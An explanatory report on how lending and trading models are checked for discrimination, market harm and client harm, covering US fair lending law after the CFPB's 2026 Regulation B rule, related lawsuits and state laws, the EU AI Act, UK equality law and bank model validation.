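# Fairness and ethical checks in credit-risk and trading models: what the rules require and how compliance is evidenced

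## What credit and trading models decide, and who can be harmed

A credit-risk model uses data to estimate how likely a borrower is to stop repaying, and a lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. A trading algorithm is a computer program that uses a model's estimates to decide some or all of the details of an order to buy or sell shares, bonds or other financial instruments. Fairness and ethical checks are the tests, limits and records a firm uses to show that its models do not discriminate unlawfully, disrupt markets or harm its clients' interests.

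The US Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes the compliance programmes that lenders developed around these laws as the likely longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. Checks on trading algorithms came later and protect different people.

### One loan application

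*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a US lending platform where software makes every approval and pricing decision. The platform's steps are a good guide to how a loan works when, for example, a person applies online to borrow $10,000 over three years.

The platform gathers information about the applicant: conventional items such as income, debts and repayment history, and often less conventional ones. A model trained on earlier loans, whose outcomes the lender already knows, turns this information into a probability that the applicant will default in each period of the loan. The lender then converts those probabilities into an expected loss:

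loss rate = (1 / P₀) × Σₜ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

Here P₀ is the amount lent, f(t) the probability of default in period t, Pₜ the amount still owed at that point and Rₜ the amount the lender expects to recover. Suppose the model estimates a 5% chance of default at the end of the first year, with $7,000 still owed, and a 4% chance at the end of the second, with $3,500 owed. If the lender would recover nothing, the expected loss is $350 plus $140, or 4.9% of the $10,000 loan.

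A lender with a 10% cut-off would approve this applicant, whose total chance of default is 9%, and refuse one at 11%. It then sets the interest rate high enough to cover the expected loss and still earn a target return. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, the target return rises with risk, so riskier borrowers pay for both a larger expected loss and a larger profit margin.

The estimate behind all this is rough. The researchers rebuilt the platform's risk model from the same variables and got an AUC of 0.665. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so the rebuilt model ranked about two pairs in three correctly, compared with one in two by chance. It was trained on loans the platform had already approved, which probably makes it look weaker than it would on the full range of applicants. Even so, any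 cut-off on a score like this will turn away many people who would have repaid.

### One share order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares in one company. The process starts with a signal, which may be a forecasting model's estimate that the price will rise or a fund manager's judgement. If the fund sent the whole order to the exchange at once, it would buy all the shares on offer at the current price and push up the price of the rest. If it bought very slowly, the price might rise before it finished.

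An execution algorithm manages that trade-off by splitting the large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. One common type aims for the day's volume-weighted average price, which is the share's average price with larger trades counting for more. If 12% of a normal day's trading in the share happens in the first half hour, the algorithm tries to buy 12% of the order, or 60,000 shares, in that half hour, perhaps a few hundred at a time. For each child order it chooses a price limit, a trading venue and an expiry time.

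Before a child order reaches the market, it must pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits on its price, size and similar features. Many of the firms in the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) run these controls on their own servers, so an order that breaches a limit is blocked before it leaves the firm's systems. Once an order passes, the exchange matches it with a seller, and the firm can compare the average price it paid with the benchmark.

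CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* lists execution, market making and arbitrage among the uses of trading algorithms. Market making means standing ready to buy and sell throughout the day, and arbitrage exploits gaps between prices. EU law counts all of these as algorithmic trading if a computer sets any part of the order rather than only routing it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026).

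### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

US law recognises two kinds of lending discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age that lenders may not base decisions on. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, the manual US bank examiners have shared since 2009, give the example of a credit card with a limit of up to $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for those over 30. Disparate treatment does not require an intent to harm. A lender also treats applicants differently if it helps a white couple clear up an error in their credit report but refuses a minority couple over a similar entry without discussing it.

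Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient business justification. The manual's example is a lender that makes no home loans under $60,000. The minimum applies to everyone but excludes more minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. The disparity alone does not prove a violation. The lender may show that the rule is a business necessity, but may still lose if another rule would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

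This second doctrine is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended its recognition under ECOA from July 2026 in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), but housing law and some state laws keep it. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported a second legal challenge in October.

A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are closely correlated. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by a researcher at the lending company Upstart, gives the length of a person's credit history as a hypothetical example. It helps to predict repayment, but it also reveals age, because a 23-year-old cannot have a 20-year history.

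People disagree about how much the word "proxy" covers. Sharma measures only how well an input reveals group membership. A narrower definition, which the paper traces to the Federal Reserve, requires that the input predict repayment *only* through its link with the group. The length of a credit history would probably pass as legitimate on that test. The CFPB's 2026 rule bars a neutral criterion only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour people by a protected characteristic. A review that records "no proxies found" therefore means little unless the file also gives the definition used.

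### Why deleting race leaves disparities in place

US lenders must keep race out of their models, but other data can still reveal it. Computer scientists call leaving out such a trait fairness through blindness, or unawareness, and have long known this weakness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper in the field, called the problem redundant encoding. It gave the example of Facebook, where removing the fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in would almost surely not hide homosexuality, because years of online activity would reveal it.

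In lending, ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can also act as proxies for protected traits such as race, and several inputs together may reveal a trait that none reveals alone. The same problem occurs in large language models. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers asked such models to price loans, removing the applicant's race but keeping the name of the university attended. The university's name activated the same layers inside the model as an explicit statement of race.

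Even if no input revealed group membership, a lender with perfect risk estimates and a single cut-off would still approve groups at different rates, because they differ in income, debt and past access to credit. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) points out that datasets built from credit reports leave out people who have never borrowed. A model trained mostly on one group may also predict less well for the others.

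A subtler cause is that borrowers with the same financial profile can have different default risks in different groups. The model that Coots and colleagues rebuilt, which used neither race nor gender, overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. When the researchers added race and gender, the estimates lined up with actual defaults for every group. Approvals under the corrected model would have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black applicants. The AUC rose just from 0.665 to 0.667, so a reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The lender could not lawfully have used the corrected model, because basing credit decisions on race and gender would be disparate treatment.

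In this case, blindness to race and gender hurt one protected group and helped another. The finding comes from a single platform, which withheld its own risk score, and the researchers had to infer race and gender from names and addresses. They cite similar errors in ordinary consumer credit scores, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to one lender.

The evidence is less clear on whether more powerful models make matters worse. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) cites work by Fuster and colleagues in which machine learning widened interest-rate gaps between groups and benefited White and Asian borrowers more than Black and Hispanic ones. It also cites a comparison that found similar gaps at fintech and conventional lenders.

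### What fairness means in each field

In credit, the person at risk is the applicant, and fairness means that people equally likely to repay should get the same decision and the same price. An order on a stock exchange specifies a price and a quantity, and the seller's race or sex does not affect whether the trade goes through. Trading law places different requirements on firms.

Other traders rely on a firm's algorithms to keep the market orderly. A faulty program that sends thousands of unintended orders can push a price far from any sensible value, and people who trade at that price can lose money. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

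Trading models must also not commit market abuse, which covers insider dealing, unlawful disclosure of inside information and price manipulation. An algorithm manipulates the price if it places large buy orders to fake demand and cancels them before anyone can sell to it. The firm must also be honest with its clients about conflicts of interest. A broker puts its own income ahead of the price its clients get if its algorithm sends their orders to a venue that pays the broker and the broker doesn't tell them.

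Clients can also be harmed without a conflict of that kind. The SEC (2025) charged the investment adviser Two Sigma over weaknesses in some of its investment models, which staff had recognised by March 2019 but the firm did not address until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned the firm's duty of care to its clients, and nobody alleged discrimination.

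### Supervisors and lawsuits

A supervisor is a public authority that inspects financial firms routinely, without waiting for a complaint. Most anti-discrimination law is not enforced this way. Black and colleagues contrast lending with employment, where the federal agency in charge acts almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer wronged them. Complaints are a weak safeguard against a discriminatory model because a refused applicant sees only one refusal and cannot tell whether the lender refused similar people from another group, whereas a supervisor's examiner can ask for the whole loan book.

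Under the US examination manual, examiners first choose the loan product, market, decision-making office and period to look at, and the groups to compare. They examine the lender's own compliance system to help decide how many files to review. They then compare the treatment of similar applicants, ask the lender about any differences they cannot explain, and assess its answer. A lender that does not correct a deficiency may face formal enforcement, and the agencies must refer a suspected pattern of discriminatory refusals to the Department of Justice.

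Trading supervisors work similarly. For its 2025 review, the FCA read the self-assessments and validation reports of ten trading firms, requested data, met the firms and gave each one feedback. In some cases it required the firm to attest that it would make the necessary progress.

Victims of lending discrimination can also sue, but lawsuits appear to concern lenders less than fair lending examinations do. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and those who worked for lenders said examinations were the main reason fair lending work got done. One lawyer said lenders search for less discriminatory models mostly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and spoke mainly to people who do this work professionally, so the interviews are better evidence of what motivates compliance staff than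 of how much discrimination they prevent.

### Who the authorities are, and which of their texts bind

In the United States, the CFPB writes the main rule on credit discrimination, Regulation B, and supervises lenders within its jurisdiction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examine banks, and the National Credit Union Administration examines credit unions. The SEC oversees securities markets and investment advisers, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures.

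In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) promotes consistent supervision of trading, while national authorities supervise the trading firms. The European Banking Authority drafts common standards for banks, and the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In the UK, the FCA supervises the conduct of lenders and trading firms, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks.

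Only some of what these bodies publish is law. Statutes such as ECOA are binding, and so are the regulations that agencies make under them, such as Regulation B. In the EU, the main law on investment firms, the MiFID II directive, sets general duties, and binding technical standards fill in the detail. The most relevant standard here is RTS 6, which sets out how firms must organise, test and control algorithmic trading. The UK has kept RTS 6 in its own law.

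Guidance has no such force. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing with practical tools and "clarified expectations" for national supervisors of algorithmic trading. The FCA states that its 2025 review creates no new requirements and that "must" in the review refers to existing duties or expectations. A firm may depart from guidance if it can show that it meets the underlying rule another way.

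Firms rely heavily on guidance because it is the best clue to what an examiner will accept. After a CFPB white paper described a method for estimating applicants' race, many lenders took it as tacit permission to test their models with that method. Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a regulation. To drop disparate impact from Regulation B, the CFPB had to publish a proposal, consider about 64,500 comments and wait 90 days after publishing the final text. The FDIC removed the same concept from its examiners' manual in 2025 with an update and an announcement, as ICBA's *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025) reported.

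## Working out which discrimination rules apply to a credit model

The person checking a credit model has to establish early whether an unintended gap between groups can break the law. As of December 2026, this depends on where the borrower lives and, in the United States, on how the borrower will use the money.

A lender may well use the same model to score loans that fall under different discrimination laws. If the applicant from the previous section wants the $10,000 over three years for a used car, ECOA is the main federal discrimination law, and the agency that writes its rules has stopped recognising disparate impact. If the money is for a new kitchen, the Fair Housing Act applies too, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act covers disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC),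 which represents borrowers and opposes the 2026 rule, points out that the Fair Housing Act covers loans to improve or maintain a home as well as mortgages.

The two Acts also protect different groups. ECOA covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Fair Housing Act leaves out age and marital status but adds disability and families with children. So if a model unintentionally refuses more older applicants, federal regulators will not treat that as a disparate-impact problem, even on the kitchen loan.

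### The three-step effects test

Regulation B used to call disparate impact the "effects test". The idea came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that demanded high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. The demands shut out far more Black workers, and the employer's motives did not matter. Courts and Congress then worked out a test in which the burden of proof moves between the two sides:

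1. The challenger identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need about as well with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a model gives heavy weight to the length of an applicant's credit history, and it approves 700 of every 1,000 White applicants and 500 of every 1,000 Black applicants. The 20-point gap alone does not satisfy step one. The challenger must also show that the credit-history input or some other feature of the model caused the gap. The Supreme Court required this "robust causality" in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the case that confirmed disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did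 not create.

At step two, the lender shows that credit history improves its loss estimates. At step three, the challenger produces a model that also uses rent payments and approves 560 Black applicants at the same expected loss. If the court accepts that model as a real alternative, the lender loses the case.

A case over the kitchen loan would still proceed this way. In a case over the car loan, the challenger would have to prove under the current Regulation B that somebody chose or applied the credit-history input in order to disadvantage Black applicants.

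### What changed in July 2026

The CFPB published its rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The CFPB deleted the effects test, which had been in Regulation B since 1977, and added a sentence saying that ECOA does not provide for one. It had never taken that position before, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

Lenders still cannot use race, sex or most other protected characteristics as model inputs. Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided the system does not count an older applicant's age against them. A lender using that exception must revalidate the score on its own data often enough to show that it is still predictive. Lenders must also still send adverse action notices and keep records.

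Two other changes affect models that do not make approval decisions, such as those that pick who sees an advertisement. Regulation B forbids lenders to discourage people from applying. The Bureau narrowed this ban to words or images suggesting that a lender would treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and declared that encouraging one group does not discourage another. NCLC, which opposes the changes, expects lenders to show their best offers to preselected audiences and steer other groups towards subprime loans. The change in wording gives that forecast some support, because the old commentary covered "acts or practices" and the new text does not.

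The other change concerns special purpose credit programmes, which let a lender reserve credit for a disadvantaged group. A for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If it uses another protected characteristic, such as age, it must have evidence that each borrower would otherwise have gone without credit because of that characteristic. A reviewer who finds such a programme in a lender's decision rules should check when it started and whether it has changed since July.

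Like the Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

### The argument over ECOA's wording

ECOA prohibits discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The dispute is over whether those words cover only a lender's reasons or also the effects of its decisions.

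The CFPB argues that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. It relies on *Inclusive Communities*, where the Supreme Court wrote that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to the consequences of actions and not only to "the mindset of actors". The Fair Housing Act has such wording, since it forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. So does one provision of the federal law on age discrimination at work, which covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. A neighboring provision bans discrimination but lacks such wording, and in 2005 the justices read it as covering only intentional discrimination. The Bureau says ECOA resembles this neighboring provision.

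Defenders of the old rule reply that *Griggs* itself used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact, and that Congress wrote ECOA three years later with *Griggs* in mind. *Inclusive Communities* is a better precedent for them. It held that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on lending, 805(a), covers disparate impact, even though that section forbids discrimination in making a housing loan "because of" race and contains no effects language.

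The Bureau responds that the Court said little about why section 805(a) allows disparate-impact claims, and relied on an older case in which the plain words appeared alongside words about effects. It also points to section 805's exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race. The Bureau argues that this exemption would be pointless if the law reached only intentional discrimination, so it shows that Congress assumed a wider reach. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let a lender ask about marital status for certain purposes, or use age in a sound scoring system. Those acts would otherwise be *disparate treatment*, so on the Bureau's argument the exemptions imply nothing about disparate impact.

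Opponents also point out that a court setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The Bureau responds that the word may distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and merely knowing conduct.

In a 1976 report, a Senate committee wrote that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, citing *Griggs*. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, relied on such reports when it adopted the effects test. Supporters of the 2026 rule object that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the operative words. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976 and only then added race to it. The Bureau's broader point, that a committee report is not a law, does not depend on the dates.

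The most intuitive argument for allowing disparate-impact claims under ECOA is that federal agencies have agreed on them for fifty years. NCLC notes that the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies jointly endorsed disparate impact under ECOA in 1994, and that administrations of both parties kept that position. Support from the courts is thinner. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that found ECOA to allow such claims, one of them in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two that assumed so without deciding. When Congress amended the Fair Housing Act, all nine appeals courts that had considered the question had found that the Act allowed disparate-impact claims. However, commenters told the Bureau that no court had ever held that ECOA bars them.

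Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Bureau presents its review as consistent with the order but bases its legal conclusion on ECOA, as it must, because a president cannot amend a statute by order. The Bureau also raises a constitutional concern that lenders who fear liability for disparities may start to balance outcomes by race, which equal protection forbids. Commenters answered that the Bureau gave no example of a lender doing this, and that credit, unlike a university place, does not go to one applicant at another's expense.

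Whether a court accepts the Bureau's reading will depend largely on how it treats section 805(a). A judge who compares the wording one provision at a time will probably agree with the Bureau, but one who looks for the closest statutory text to ECOA that the Supreme Court has interpreted will find a lending provision that covers disparate impact. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Bureau's view carries less weight than it once would have. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

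### The two lawsuits

Two sets of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to strike down the rule. The earlier case began in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as the National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and SolasAI develops software, so both may have a commercial interest in whether lenders keep testing.

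The complaint challenges how the Bureau made the rule as well as its content. It alleges that the Bureau gave the public only 32 days to comment, skipped a required consultation with small businesses and answered the comments inadequately. The plaintiffs also call the rule "independently invalid" because of how the Bureau's acting director got the job, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). A judge who accepted that argument could strike down the rule without deciding what "on the basis of" means.

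The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They challenge all three parts of the rule. The federal government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer is not due before the end of December.

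The choice of court may matter. The appeals court for Washington, D.C., is one of two that assumed, without deciding, that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and it noted in the same case that the statute lacks effects language. The appeals court that covers Massachusetts is not among the four in the Bureau's count.

The D.C. plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case runs, so lenders are working under the new text. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid, so it should protect these lenders until any such ruling. This protection covers only claims under ECOA.

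### Housing law and state law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court has interpreted the Act itself that way. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but a repeal would not change the Court's interpretation.

For the car loan, state law matters most. By NCLC's count, every state except Mississippi has some statute against credit discrimination. Some of these statutes allow disparate-impact claims, through either a regulation or court decisions. State judges do not have to follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA when they interpret their own states' statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added a discriminatory-effects standard to its housing law in May 2026.

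New Jersey has also adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court in September to strike it down. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

California may follow. Place (2026) reported on 3 September, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, that the state's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in lending and housing. Passage by the legislature does not make the bill law, so a lender with Californian borrowers should check whether it was enacted before adding it to its list of duties.

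Most nationwide lenders will not want a separate model for each state, so they tend to hold the whole model to the rules of the strictest state where they do business.

### The unfair-practices standard

Regulators have also tried to use the general ban on unfair practices against discrimination. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The FTC has long applied this definition, and Congress gave the CFPB nearly the same one in 2010.

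In the example above, suppose the refused applicants who would have repaid borrow elsewhere and pay $900 more in interest each. That is an injury, and they could hardly have avoided it, since they couldn't see the model or quickly lengthen their credit history. The lender would point to the benefits of the credit-history input, such as lower losses and cheaper loans for everyone else. But if the model with rent payments yields the same losses, the input has little benefit to weigh against the harm.

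Unlike the effects test, this standard does not require a challenger to identify a protected group or compare approval rates, so a White applicant with a short credit history could complain of the same injury. The lender's business need does not decide the outcome, because the decision-maker weighs harm against benefit to consumers and competition. An alternative model is useful evidence, but the standard has no separate step for considering one. The standard can also be more lenient than the effects test, because an input that lowers prices enough for most borrowers might pass despite a wide gap between racial groups.

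In March 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, including in financial products that ECOA does not cover. A federal court in Texas threw out that instruction in 2023, holding that Congress had not clearly given the Bureau that power. States have their own unfairness laws, so a lender that checks only the discrimination statutes can miss a rule that applies. Massachusetts relied partly on its unfairness law in a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

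### Why lenders still test, and the risk in testing

Some lenders have asked whether they may stop measuring disparities. Others want to know whether they may continue, and commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws involved.

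Lenders still have a reason to test for disparate impact, because those other laws still apply. One anonymous commenter predicted no material change in how banks organise this work, because states and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. That forecast may be wrong. Federal examinations drove most of this work, according to the people Black and colleagues interviewed, and examiners no longer look for disparate impact. A lender that makes only car loans, in states with weak laws, has much less reason to test than it had in 2024.

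Even that lender still faces legal risk, because disparate treatment remains illegal and a large unexplained gap can be evidence of it. Industry commenters asked the Bureau to declare that statistical imbalances alone never prove intent, but it left the question to the courts. Applicants also have five years to sue under ECOA, and the law could change in that time through a new rule after an election or an appeals court decision. Some lenders also test for commercial reasons. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, the model overestimated women's risk, so the lender was probably turning away creditworthy women.

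Others argue that testing a model when the law does not require it creates its own risk. ECOA's privilege covers some voluntary self-tests, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, but not an analysis of existing loan files. A plaintiff may therefore obtain a spreadsheet of approval rates by estimated race, which looks bad if the lender did not act on it. Many lenders have lawyers commission the analysis so that they can claim attorney-client privilege.

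A lender takes a more serious legal risk when it changes a model because of its racial results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, which an employer can justify only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. If the same reasoning applies to credit, a lender that replaces its car-loan model because of racial results cannot use ECOA's effects test as its justification while the 2026 rule stands. It would have to rely on a state law, and the mortgage lenders suing New Jersey argue that federal law does not allow that either.

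This argument is strong against some actions and weak against others. Separate cut-offs for each race are disparate treatment under any reading. Measuring outcomes afterwards, with estimates of race that are never fed into the model, changes no applicant's decision. Choosing between two race-blind models partly because one has a smaller gap between races falls in between. In *Ricci*, the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. By analogy, a lender is on safer ground comparing candidate models before launch than withdrawing a working model because of who it approved, though no appeals court has yet applied *Ricci* to the choice of a credit model. The file should record a business reason for the choice and the law that required the comparison.

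### The European Union

European equality law determines whether a disparity is unlawful, and the AI Act determines how a lender must build and supervise its credit model.

EU equality directives forbid indirect discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin and of sex in services to the public, including loans. A neutral criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, whatever the lender's intent, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directives do not cover age, disability or religion in lending, though many national laws do. In 2018, after a refused applicant complained, Finland's equality tribunal prohibited a credit company, Svea Ekonomi, from scoring applicants by sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The tribunal found that he would have got the loan had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This was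 direct discrimination, which is easier to identify than indirect discrimination. From 20 November 2026, a new Consumer Credit Directive will also forbid lenders to discriminate on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers many more grounds.

Under Annex III of the AI Act, by contrast, AI systems are high-risk if they evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. Legislators explained in the preamble that such scores determine access to money and to essentials like housing, electricity and telephone service, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The category covers loans to sole traders, who are natural persons, but not loans to companies.

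The list has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a model that flags a forged payslip is not high-risk under this heading. The exception may not apply if a lender feeds the fraud score into the credit decision as a general sign of unreliability, because the system then helps to evaluate creditworthiness. The preamble also excludes models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. This exclusion is of limited use to banks, because EU banking rules expect them to use the same default estimates when they approve loans.

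Lenders have also looked for other ways to avoid the Act's requirements. A provider can show that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, which is more or less what a credit score does. Lenders have a better argument for the oldest scorecards, because Commission guidelines of February 2025 suggest that some uses of logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, are too basic to count as AI. The passage is hard to interpret, so a lender relying on it should write down why its own system qualifies.

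The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The duties include examining training data for bias and producing extensive documentation. They apply to a system already in service by that date only if its design later changes significantly, so retraining a model may trigger them. The delay does not affect equality law, which already applies to credit models.

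### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, an applicant who is refused credit can sue under the Equality Act 2010. A lender discriminates indirectly if a practice it applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the applicant suffers that disadvantage, and the lender cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a model that gives weight to the length of a British credit history disadvantages recent immigrants, which could be indirect race discrimination because the Act counts nationality as part of race.

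The lender carries more of the burden here than in the American test. The claimant does not have to produce an alternative model, and the lender will struggle to prove proportionality if a less discriminatory method would have achieved the same aim. The claimant also does not have to explain why the model disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test at lower rates for unknown reasons, and the UK Supreme Court held that they did not have to establish the cause. That precedent fits complaints about complicated credit models well. Age is the main exception, because a financial firm may use it to assess risk if it relies on relevant information from a reasonable source.

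The FCA supervises how firms handle disparities under its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, monitor those outcomes, and check whether some groups fare worse than others. A gap is not automatically a breach, but a firm that never checked for one falls short of what the FCA expects, even if no one has proved discrimination. Customers cannot sue under the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

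### The rules side by side

| Rule | Do unintended disparities count? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Not under the CFPB's rule in force since 21 July 2026; two lawsuits challenge it | CFPB, bank regulators, FTC, Justice Department, private plaintiffs |
| US: Fair Housing Act (home loans, including home improvement) | Yes, under the three-step test | Housing department, Justice Department, private plaintiffs |
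| US: state credit and housing laws | In some states, including New Jersey and New York | State attorneys general and regulators, often private plaintiffs |
| US: federal ban on unfair practices | Only as part of an injury that outweighs the benefits; a court rejected the CFPB's use of it against discrimination | FTC, CFPB |
| EU: equality directives | Yes, for sex and racial or ethnic origin, unless the lender can justify them | National courts and equality bodies |
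| EU: AI Act | No ban on disparities as such; a duty to examine data for bias from 2 December 2027 | National authorities, usually the financial supervisor |
| Great Britain: Equality Act 2010 | Yes, unless proportionate; wide exception for age | County and sheriff courts, Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| UK: Consumer Duty | They call for investigation and may reveal a breach | FCA |

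## Deciding who checks the models inside a bank

Once a bank knows which rules apply to a credit model, it has to decide who will check the model against them. The usual arrangements come from banking supervision, where the main worry is that a bad model will lose the bank money. Staff who look for discrimination have had to fit their work around these arrangements.

Large banks commonly divide responsibility into lines of defence. The first line is the business that makes the loans, including the data scientists who build its models. The second line is separate risk and compliance staff who check that work, usually including the model validators and the fair lending team, which is responsible for keeping the bank within the discrimination laws. Internal audit reports separately and checks whether everyone else followed the procedure.

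### From inventory to audit

Suppose a bank wants a new model for its car loans. Its data scientists enter the model in the inventory, the bank's register of models in use or under development. A useful entry names the model's owner and purpose, the data it uses, its known limits and the decisions that depend on it. The inventory can also show how an error might spread. If the same credit-bureau file feeds both the approval model and the pricing model, a mistake in the file affects both. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, reports that some banks in Singapore use the inventory to find such links, while others use it to set checkpoints over a model's life. The inventory is a sensible place for a reviewer to start, because a model missing from it has probably missed every later check too.

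The bank then rates the model's risk, which determines how much checking it gets. The data scientists write down what the model is for, choose the data and test the model on loans they did not use to build it, including more recent ones.

People who did not build the model then validate it, normally before the bank first uses it. US bank regulators divide validation into three parts. The review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For the car-loan model, that includes asking whether data from years of low unemployment will predict defaults in a recession. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 9% chance of default, about 90 should have defaulted. Ongoing monitoring repeats such comparisons as customers, products and the economy change.

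Outcomes analysis could reveal unfairness as well as error. Suppose the 1,000 borrowers were 500 women and 500 men, and the model predicted 45 defaults in each group. If 30 women and 60 men defaulted, the total would match the predicted 90, but the model would have overestimated the women's risk by half. The US guidance on model risk does not call for validators to split results by group, and many validators lack the data on borrowers' sex or race needed to do so.

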